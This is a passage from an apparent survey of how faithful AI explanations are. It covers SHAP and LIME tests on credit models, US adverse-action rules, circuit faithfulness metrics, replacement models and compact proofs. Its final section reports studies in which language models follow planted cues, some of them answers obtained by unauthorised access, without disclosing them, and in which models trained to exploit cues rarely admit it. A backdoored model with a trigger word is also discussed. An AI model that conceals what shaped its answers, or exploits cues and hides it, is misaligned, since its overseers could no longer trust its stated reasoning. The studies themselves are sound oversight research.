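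| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | Single comparison |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" does not settle which measure to use, because it leaves open what an explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the listed features, while sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support it. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, research will not find one correct measure. An auditor has to decide what the explanation is meant to show in a particular use and then choose a measure to test that.

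Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures define different quantities and would still disagree if analysts computed them perfectly, because their rewritten versions reproduce each measure exactly. They are responding to the objection that there is only one quantity to measure, and that methods disagree because they use too few samples or produce unnatural inputs, so better methods would agree. They accept that some choices, such as the baseline for removed features, could count as either a matter of definition or a source of error.

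The reply works for the rejected applicant, where the calculations involved no sampling and the model's score was known for every combination of factors. It helps less when two scores conflict for a real network, since part of the conflict may still come from how the model responds to unnatural inputs. The analysis also covers only measures that use the model's scores on different inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation would reject all eight measures, and Shanklin and colleagues do not try to settle that dispute.

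### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give accurate reasons for denying credit and limits how they choose those reasons. If a creditor uses a scoring system, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded", according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The creditor must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

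The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons but does not require any particular method. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up the points given for each factor. Such a scorecard has no interactions between factors, so dividing up joint effects gives the same attribution as replacing factors one at a time, if the reference is the same.

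In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published circulars stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to decisions made by complex algorithms. In the 2022 circular, the bureau told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of methods that only approximate the model, but did not specify how. On May 12, 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with other guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. The National Consumer Law Center's summary of *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says that the notice did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

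The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes in the 2026 rule: the end of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. None of them alters that duty. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the rule also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, the kind of discrimination that notices are mainly meant to discourage. Lenders therefore must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the circulars' reminder to check methods that only approximate the model.

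Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given to a rejected applicant. It groups related features into factors, uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest shares. The choice of reference can change which reasons are named. If the reference applicant has thirty years of credit history, the notice may put length of history first, even though people who barely qualified had histories as short as the rejected applicant's. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the standard for approval better serves the law's purpose, because the notice should tell people where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a more favourable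 profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

The law is less useful when factors interact. For the applicant with four problems, a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, whose shares are 3 and 2.5. It would omit history and utilisation, whose shares are 2 each, although correcting either would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

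Choosing the factors with the largest individual effects would fix this notice but fail in other cases. Suppose a model applies a penalty if an applicant has either a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid judgment, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero and neither would appear in the notice. SHAP would assign half the penalty to each. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal purposes show what is at stake in the choice but do not provide a rule for making it. The lender in the four-problem example could list all four factors, but that is not a general solution for models with hundreds of features.

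### Tests of commercial tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) worked with the nonprofit FinRegLab to test how well existing tools identify the reasons for a credit rejection. They trained credit models on US credit bureau data, selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, and treated them as rejected. Several companies and the research team then used versions of SHAP or LIME to name four features behind each rejection.

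The researchers did not know the true reasons, so they compared the tools with one another and with randomly chosen features. In one test, they looked for another real applicant with similar values on the four features and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it did, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the other test, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the predicted risk fell below 10%. The figures below are averages over four versions of SHAP that ranked features by how much they raised the predicted risk, and three versions of LIME.

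| Features named by | Complex models: similar applicants accepted | Complex models: rejections reversed | Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | Logistic regression: rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For the complex models, SHAP did much better than LIME on both tests, and LIME was only slightly better than chance. For the logistic regression, SHAP did better when the researchers looked for similar applicants, but LIME did better when they changed the features. This is some evidence that measures conflict on real credit data as well as in constructed examples, but the averages cover few tools and the results varied widely. For example, the four versions of SHAP reversed between 2% and 27% of the logistic regression's rejections.

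The two tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and each has a weakness that the other avoids. Looking for similar applicants uses only real people, but people who match on four features usually match on related ones too. A tool could name a feature that the model ignores and still pass if that feature closely follows one that the model uses. Changing the features can detect this mistake, but it creates combinations that may never occur. Blattner and colleagues partly dealt with the problem by also changing the features most closely correlated with the named ones. In the complex models, the features named by all four versions of SHAP had a larger effect than their closest correlates.

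How an analyst used a tool also made a large difference. One version of SHAP ranked features by the size of their effect regardless of direction, and for the complex models 24% of the similar applicants were accepted. The reasons it gave for a rejection could therefore include a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour.

Even the best result reversed only 15% of the complex models' rejections. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since four out of hundreds can rarely change the prediction much, and partly to applicants who were far from the threshold. The study is three years old and did not test the wording that applicants receive, but it shows that lenders can compare explanation tools on their own models without knowing the true reasons for each decision.

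### What attributions cannot establish

Correlated features also limit what any ranking can do. When two features carry nearly the same information, a developer can often train two equally accurate models, one relying more on the first feature and the other more on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts first whichever feature the model relies on more, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one does not leave the two features tied. An auditor who sees the top reason change after retraining should not assume that the explanation was wrong, because the model may have changed which feature it uses. An auditor who needs a stable answer can treat the correlated features as a group. Blattner and colleagues found that most disagreements between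 their better tools disappeared when they took correlations and families of features into account.

Other limits apply even to a single fixed model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attributions that are complete and linear. Completeness has a different meaning here, namely that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline population:

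$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the input.

The difficulty arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose the model uses only income, gives an applicant a 0.6 probability of approval, and gives the baseline population an average of 0.5. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at 0.1, whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the applicant's probability. A reader who took the positive score to mean that more income would help could be wrong.

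Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same problem occurs with any number of features. Suppose a reviewer uses an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how a model responds to small changes in one feature, for example that it ignores a watermark on an X-ray or that it reacts to it. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting the reaction in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest probability of clearing any model that ignores the watermark. For every complete and linear method,

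$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If a reviewer is guaranteed to detect at least 80% of reactions to the watermark, whatever the model, they are therefore guaranteed to clear only 20% of the models that ignore it, which is no better than flipping a biased coin. The proof takes two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts their outputs further away until the averages match, so that both models have the same attribution.

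The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the reviewer is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with a wide choice of simple behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition, but linear models do not. Some lenders force their models to be monotone, so that the predicted risk can never rise with income, and this rules out many of the models that the proof needs. The direction of the effect is then known in advance, but a large attribution still doesn't show that a small rise in income would help, because the model may be flat near that applicant.

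Sensitivity and specificity here are worst cases over all models in the class, and training might rarely produce the models responsible for them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change raises the output and which features the output is sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the input could do better, but on images every method was close to chance.

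These results need not contradict the tests on credit models, where SHAP did best on the complex ones, because the researchers asked different questions. Blattner and colleagues mostly asked which features separate a rejected applicant from approved ones. SHAP suits that question because it compares the applicant with a reference population. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if one feature changed slightly, which such a comparison need not show. A lender could therefore use SHAP to list the reasons for a refusal and still mislead applicants by advising them to change those features.

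Anyone who can run the model can test directly how small changes to a feature affect the output. To establish the correct answers in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each input, varied one feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. A lender's auditor could do the same with a suspect feature, as long as the altered records remained plausible. The vendor would have to let the auditor submit applications to the model but would not have to release the model itself.

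## Fidelity of circuits and other accounts of a network's internals

Researchers test an attribution by changing the model's input. A circuit is a claim about mechanism, so they test it by changing the network itself. They disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit alone still performs the task. The result is usually a single percentage, which depends on both the circuit and how the researchers disabled everything else.

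### Scoring a circuit

One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a language model that *MechRL* (2026) describes as having 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between words, and MLPs process the information at each word separately. The researchers who found the circuit report that it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary".

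Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe how the test works. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The researchers run the whole model and subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". They then run the model on the same sentence again, but replace the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences in which no name occurs twice. Those averages carry no information about which name the sentence repeats. Finally, the researchers divide the new difference by the original one:

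$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{F_{\text{correct}}-F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}}-M_{\text{incorrect}}}\times 100\%$$

Here $M$ is the logits of the full model and $F$ is the logits with everything outside the circuit ablated. At 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does, and at a negative score it favours the wrong one. A score above 100% is also infidelity, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the model does. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced this circuit, reported a score of 87%.

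*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a version that subtracts a baseline, so that a circuit gets no credit for performance that survives without it:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x)-m(\emptyset,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x)-m(\emptyset,x)]}$$

In this formula, $m$ is any measure of performance, $C$ is the circuit, and $\emptyset$ is the network with every component ablated. The score isolates the contribution of the components under study only if the baseline and the test treat all other components the same way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a baseline with all attention heads and MLP neurons ablated, but its test of the circuit leaves every attention head and all neurons before layer 16 intact. Its score for the neurons under study therefore includes whatever those other parts achieve on their own.

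### The effect of the ablation method

Suppose a model favours the right answer by 4. The circuit contributes 3, and a component outside it adds 1 on every input. Replacing that component's output with its average keeps the 1, so the circuit recovers 4 out of 4, or 100%. Replacing the output with zero removes the 1, so the circuit recovers 3 out of 4, or 75%. Subtracting a baseline calculated by the same method would not change either figure.

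Neither analyst has made a mistake, because the two tests concern different claims. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies between inputs. In the GPT-2 example, it tests how the model chooses between the two names, but leaves intact the information that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes that information too. It can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so part of the change it produces may be an artefact.

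Miller and colleagues rescored the GPT-2 circuit under several combinations of three choices: whether to replace outputs with averages or with values from a single altered sentence, whether to ablate whole components or individual connections, and whether to do so at every word or only at the words the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination they thought closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

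The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 on one sentence and by 0.5 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and by 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for each sentence gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score on the real circuit when they averaged the percentages. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

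Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a written program, so the true algorithm is known. In one, a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, which replaces each value with one from another input. Three search algorithms that used resampling matched the resampling circuit perfectly but appeared to make mistakes when researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit.

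*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit in a Llama model with a set of attention heads of near-zero importance. Under zero ablation, the unimportant heads had the highest faithfulness of any set on several languages. Removing these heads did much less damage than removing the circuit, which suggests that other heads duplicated their work or that ablation had removed heads that interfered with the task.

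For this reason, some researchers also test what happens when they remove the circuit and keep everything else. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) argues that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but the intact model may depend on the circuit very little because other components can compensate. The two tests parallel sufficiency and comprehensiveness for lists of reasons, and a circuit can pass either test and fail the other. It also helps to compare circuits with chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Beating random sets is a low bar, however, and circuits do less consistently well on other tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits, and those from trained transformers met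 its criteria only to varying degrees.

To interpret a faithfulness score, a reviewer needs to know the ablation method, the baseline and how much the score varies across inputs. Without these details, a score of 87% for one circuit can't be compared with 95% for another.

### Replacement models and their error terms

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits built from them hard to read. Many researchers instead train a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP that produces nearly the same output from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to concepts that people can name. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features could contribute to all later layers, for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the MLPs with these transcoders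 gives a replacement model that researchers can study instead of the original.

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the paper's own tasks, but the two sets of prompts differ too much to compare the figures. The paper also concludes that the quality of the replacement cannot explain why no circuit of a certain kind was found in that model. Agreement on the next token is weak support for this conclusion, because a replacement can predict the same token through a different computation.

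To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by freezing the original model's attention patterns and adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce its internal activity. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also explains, the corrected version can then match the original exactly on that prompt. Because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, this match is not evidence that the features are right. A better test is how much of the computation passes through the features rather than the error terms.

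*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores for attribution graphs. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that flows through the graph's features. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the graph's nodes that come from those features, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter because a chain of steps counts only if no step depends on an error term. If features supply 90% of the input at every step, they carry only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence through a five-step chain. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its features explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

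Both scores describe the replacement, so Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the original model responds to changes in the same way. They altered the same internal activity in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also leave out some mechanisms altogether. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model selected B over the other options.

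Reconstructing a layer's activity and preserving the model's behaviour are also different goals. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for the output. This reconstructed the layer's activity less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original (measured by KL divergence). They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect behaviour. Many features also depended on the training run. About 9,800 of roughly 32,000 features had a close match in a second run on the same layer, and with a million features, only about 22,000 did. Two honest analysts could therefore give a reviewer largely different lists of features for the same layer.

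Another common figure is the loss recovered. A language model's loss is lower when it gives more probability to the correct next word. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines the measure as

$$\Phi=1-\frac{L_{\text{replaced}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zeroing the layer that the features replace. Suppose the model's loss is 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 10, and the replacement has a loss of 2.8. The loss recovered is 90%, which sounds close. But loss is a logarithm, so a rise of 0.8 means that the typical probability of the correct word has fallen by more than half. The score looks good mainly because a network with a whole layer missing performs so badly. Results can also vary within one model. In a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the average was above 0.9 for the first layer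 but 0.13 for the last.

### Simplified models in unfamiliar conditions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplification that matches a model in familiar conditions still matches it in unfamiliar ones. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in long sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the few directions along which its representations varied most.

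With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences with bracket arrangements seen in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A reviewer who studied the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error with another simplification, which made the layer attend only to the bracket it weighted most heavily. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. A simplification can therefore match the original in one unfamiliar condition and differ from it in another.

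The gaps were smaller in four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. For models trained on Java, the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came from simplifying one attention head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. When the next characters belonged to a repeated name, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. Deeper nesting in Java code produced no clear gap, possibly because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

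The likely cause is that these methods keep what varies most in the data, which may not be what matters most in new conditions. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to more varied data would sometimes help. But the analyst would have to know in advance which conditions to include, and the simplification could still omit a feature that varies little. The experiments also used small models and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might widen the gaps.

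Circuits can also depend on the wording of the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit derived from sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. This is weaker evidence than Friedman and colleagues provide, because the circuit was barely faithful even on the sentences it was derived from.

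### A small remainder

These results support a general argument against relying on high scores. Reviewers often worry about a specific, rare behaviour, but recovered performance is an average over ordinary inputs. In the example where zeroing a layer raises the model's loss from 2 to 10, suppose the model behaves badly at one word in 10,000. If the replacement reproduces everything except this behaviour, and the omission adds 10 to the loss at those words, the average loss rises by 0.001 and the loss recovered is still about 99.99%. If the test data never trigger the behaviour, the score is 100%.

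A small part of a network's activity can contain a whole ability. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy and a hard classification task. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activity varied most, the network still performed the easy task perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard task was at chance until they kept at least four directions.

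The remainder can also be largest on the inputs a reviewer cares about. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, which it refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike typical text, but attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose.

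An explanation can score highly even if the network has a hidden behaviour, but this does not show that such a behaviour is likely. The explanation's errors may sometimes even reveal the behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* examined a small model that researchers had trained to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger word. They described the model with a crosscoder, which reconstructs several layers from one set of features, and trained the crosscoder without any examples of the trigger. One of the error terms, which measures how strongly features interact, was still higher for the trigger than for most other words. A reviewer could investigate inputs with unusually large errors, although this test involved one small model and a trigger that the researchers already knew.

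### Bounds on the remainder

A stronger reply is to prove a limit on what the unexplained parts of a network can do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues call their method a worst-case ablation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The proof assumes that these parts take whatever values would harm performance most, rather than typical values. If the model still meets a certain accuracy, the result holds for every input, including untested ones.

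Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models paid more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that received the most attention. One could prove a model's accuracy without knowing how it works by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A compact proof uses the explanation to avoid most of that computation.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
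|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one part of the model, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a model of this design must be right on a sequence if it is right on all the related simpler ones. The last proof is valid but useless. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so the bound can also be used to measure the explanation's fidelity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate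 any mechanistic explanation on this basis.

Even with the 95.3% bound, the model could be wrong on almost 800,000 sequences, and an accuracy bound doesn't show what those errors are. A reviewer worried about one particular output needs a bound on how often that output occurs. The method can in principle provide one, because it works for any property that someone can specify formally. However, a property like "does not deceive the user" is very hard to specify formally, unlike "names the largest number", which is easy.

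Network depth is a further obstacle. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* extends the method to explanations built from sparse features. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible gap between the real and the reconstructed activity after layer $l$, $K_l$ the most by which the layer can magnify a gap, and $\delta_l$ the new error at that layer. Then

$$\varepsilon_l\leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

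If each of 20 layers can double a gap and adds an error of 0.01, the final bound is above 10,000. The real errors may partly cancel out, but the proof cannot rely on this unless someone can explain why they do. In the model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for single MLP layers but not for the whole network.

Other researchers prove narrower statements. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) outlines a way to prove that a network has a required property by proving that a simplified network has it and that the simplification covers everything the original can do. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's output throughout a region around chosen inputs.

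They compared such circuits with ordinary ones on four image datasets. The ordinary method tested only sampled inputs, and its circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits stayed within it in every case and were only slightly larger. Finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while finding an ordinary one took less than a second. The networks were small by current standards.

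Methods that only describe a network have scaled much further. Besides the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of its software on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Shabalin and Piotrowski analysed one with 27 billion. *CLT-Forge* reports training a set of features for the billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight high-end processors. For models of these sizes, a reviewer can get a partial description with measured errors, but not yet a useful proof that the errors are harmless.

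### Networks that share an interpretation

If a small network and a large one perform a task in the same way, a reviewer could study the small one instead. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test for this without first describing the algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

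They estimate this by making variants of each network, changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then compare the internal representations of the networks and their variants. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network. The score is 1 if each network is closer to its own variant only half the time, because the representations then do not distinguish the two networks.

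Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 transformers they had built, each using one of six known algorithms to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different algorithms averaged 0.43 when both algorithms began by sorting the list, but only 0.01 when one began by sorting and the other counted.

Sun and Toneva then tried the task of completing sentences with the right name on trained language models. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, which agrees with earlier research on their circuits. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

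This comparison is stricter than checking whether outputs agree, which Chlenski and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to whether two models share reasons. But a match on one task does not establish a match on others, so a reviewer would have to repeat the test for each behaviour of interest. The method also requires a circuit for each language model, including the large one, to determine which components can be changed safely. If a circuit omits something important, the variants may no longer use the same algorithm. A match would also not identify the algorithm, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and several circuits can fit one algorithm, as Sun and Toneva note.

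## Fidelity of the reasons a language model states

A lender's language model might recommend rejecting a loan applicant and write a paragraph citing the applicant's debts as the reason. This explanation is much easier to read than a circuit, but the model generates it like any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached its recommendation.

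The reasons that the model writes in its chain of thought, before its answer, can affect the answer because the model reads its own text as it goes on, but reasons it writes afterward cannot. The model can also read the application while it writes, so something in the application can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe several ways such reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the question and then write an argument for it. Or it may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. No single test detects every kind of failure. Researchers look for unused reasoning by altering or deleting the text and checking whether the answer changes. To look for unreported influences, they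 usually insert a cue.

### The cue-insertion test

Since nobody knows everything that influenced an answer, researchers add an influence of their own. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they count the cue as having influenced it, and a person or another model checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The result is a disclosure rate:

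$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{answers switched to the cued option, with the cue mentioned}}{\text{answers switched to the cued option}}$$

The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of cue, including the user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. According to The Decoder, the rates fell to 20% and 29% for the more problematic cues. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for exploiting cues during training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that those models disclosed the exploitation less than 2% of the time.

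Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a cue and then with cues pointing to a wrong answer. Text cues changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and was only weakly related to model size. Young also scored the same reasoning by searching for telltale phrases and passing the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

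| Cue | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed previous answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All text cues | 69.7% | 82.6% |

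Part of the difference probably comes from what each method counted. The phrase search counted any matching phrase, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by the first method and top by the second, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across both.

Young reported a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues reported 39%. The choice of judge may also explain part of this gap. Young's cues were more explicit, which could have raised the rate. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used Chen and colleagues' wording and still got a much higher rate than they did when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts, the rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure. A published disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing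 which judge was used and what counted as a mention.

Which text the judge reads also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the cue about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer did so only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A loan officer who saw only the final answer would have missed most of what the reasoning disclosed.

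### Measurements on current models

Anthropic stated in several system cards that cue tests no longer worked because newer models rarely used the cues. Redwood Research disputed this after running the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series. Every Claude model still switched to cued answers, though less often than older models when the cue was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues relatively often and rarely mentioned them. For the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, Redwood could see only a summary of the reasoning. The low rates of mentioning cues it found for these models are therefore good evidence of what an outside reviewer would learn, but weaker evidence of what the full reasoning contained.

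All 30 models disclosed wrong cues more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from a flaw in the test. A model that failed a question the first time may solve it the second time without using the cue, and the test then counts its failure to mention the cue as an omission. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a set of science questions twice with no cue and corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. When Redwood removed the questions that models sometimes solved unaided, the gap fell to 19 points. Young's figures are less exposed to this problem because all the cues in that study pointed to wrong answers.

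Developers publish few figures that outsiders can compare. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes scores from an automated audit, which still finds unfaithful thinking, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not systematically include faithfulness tests.

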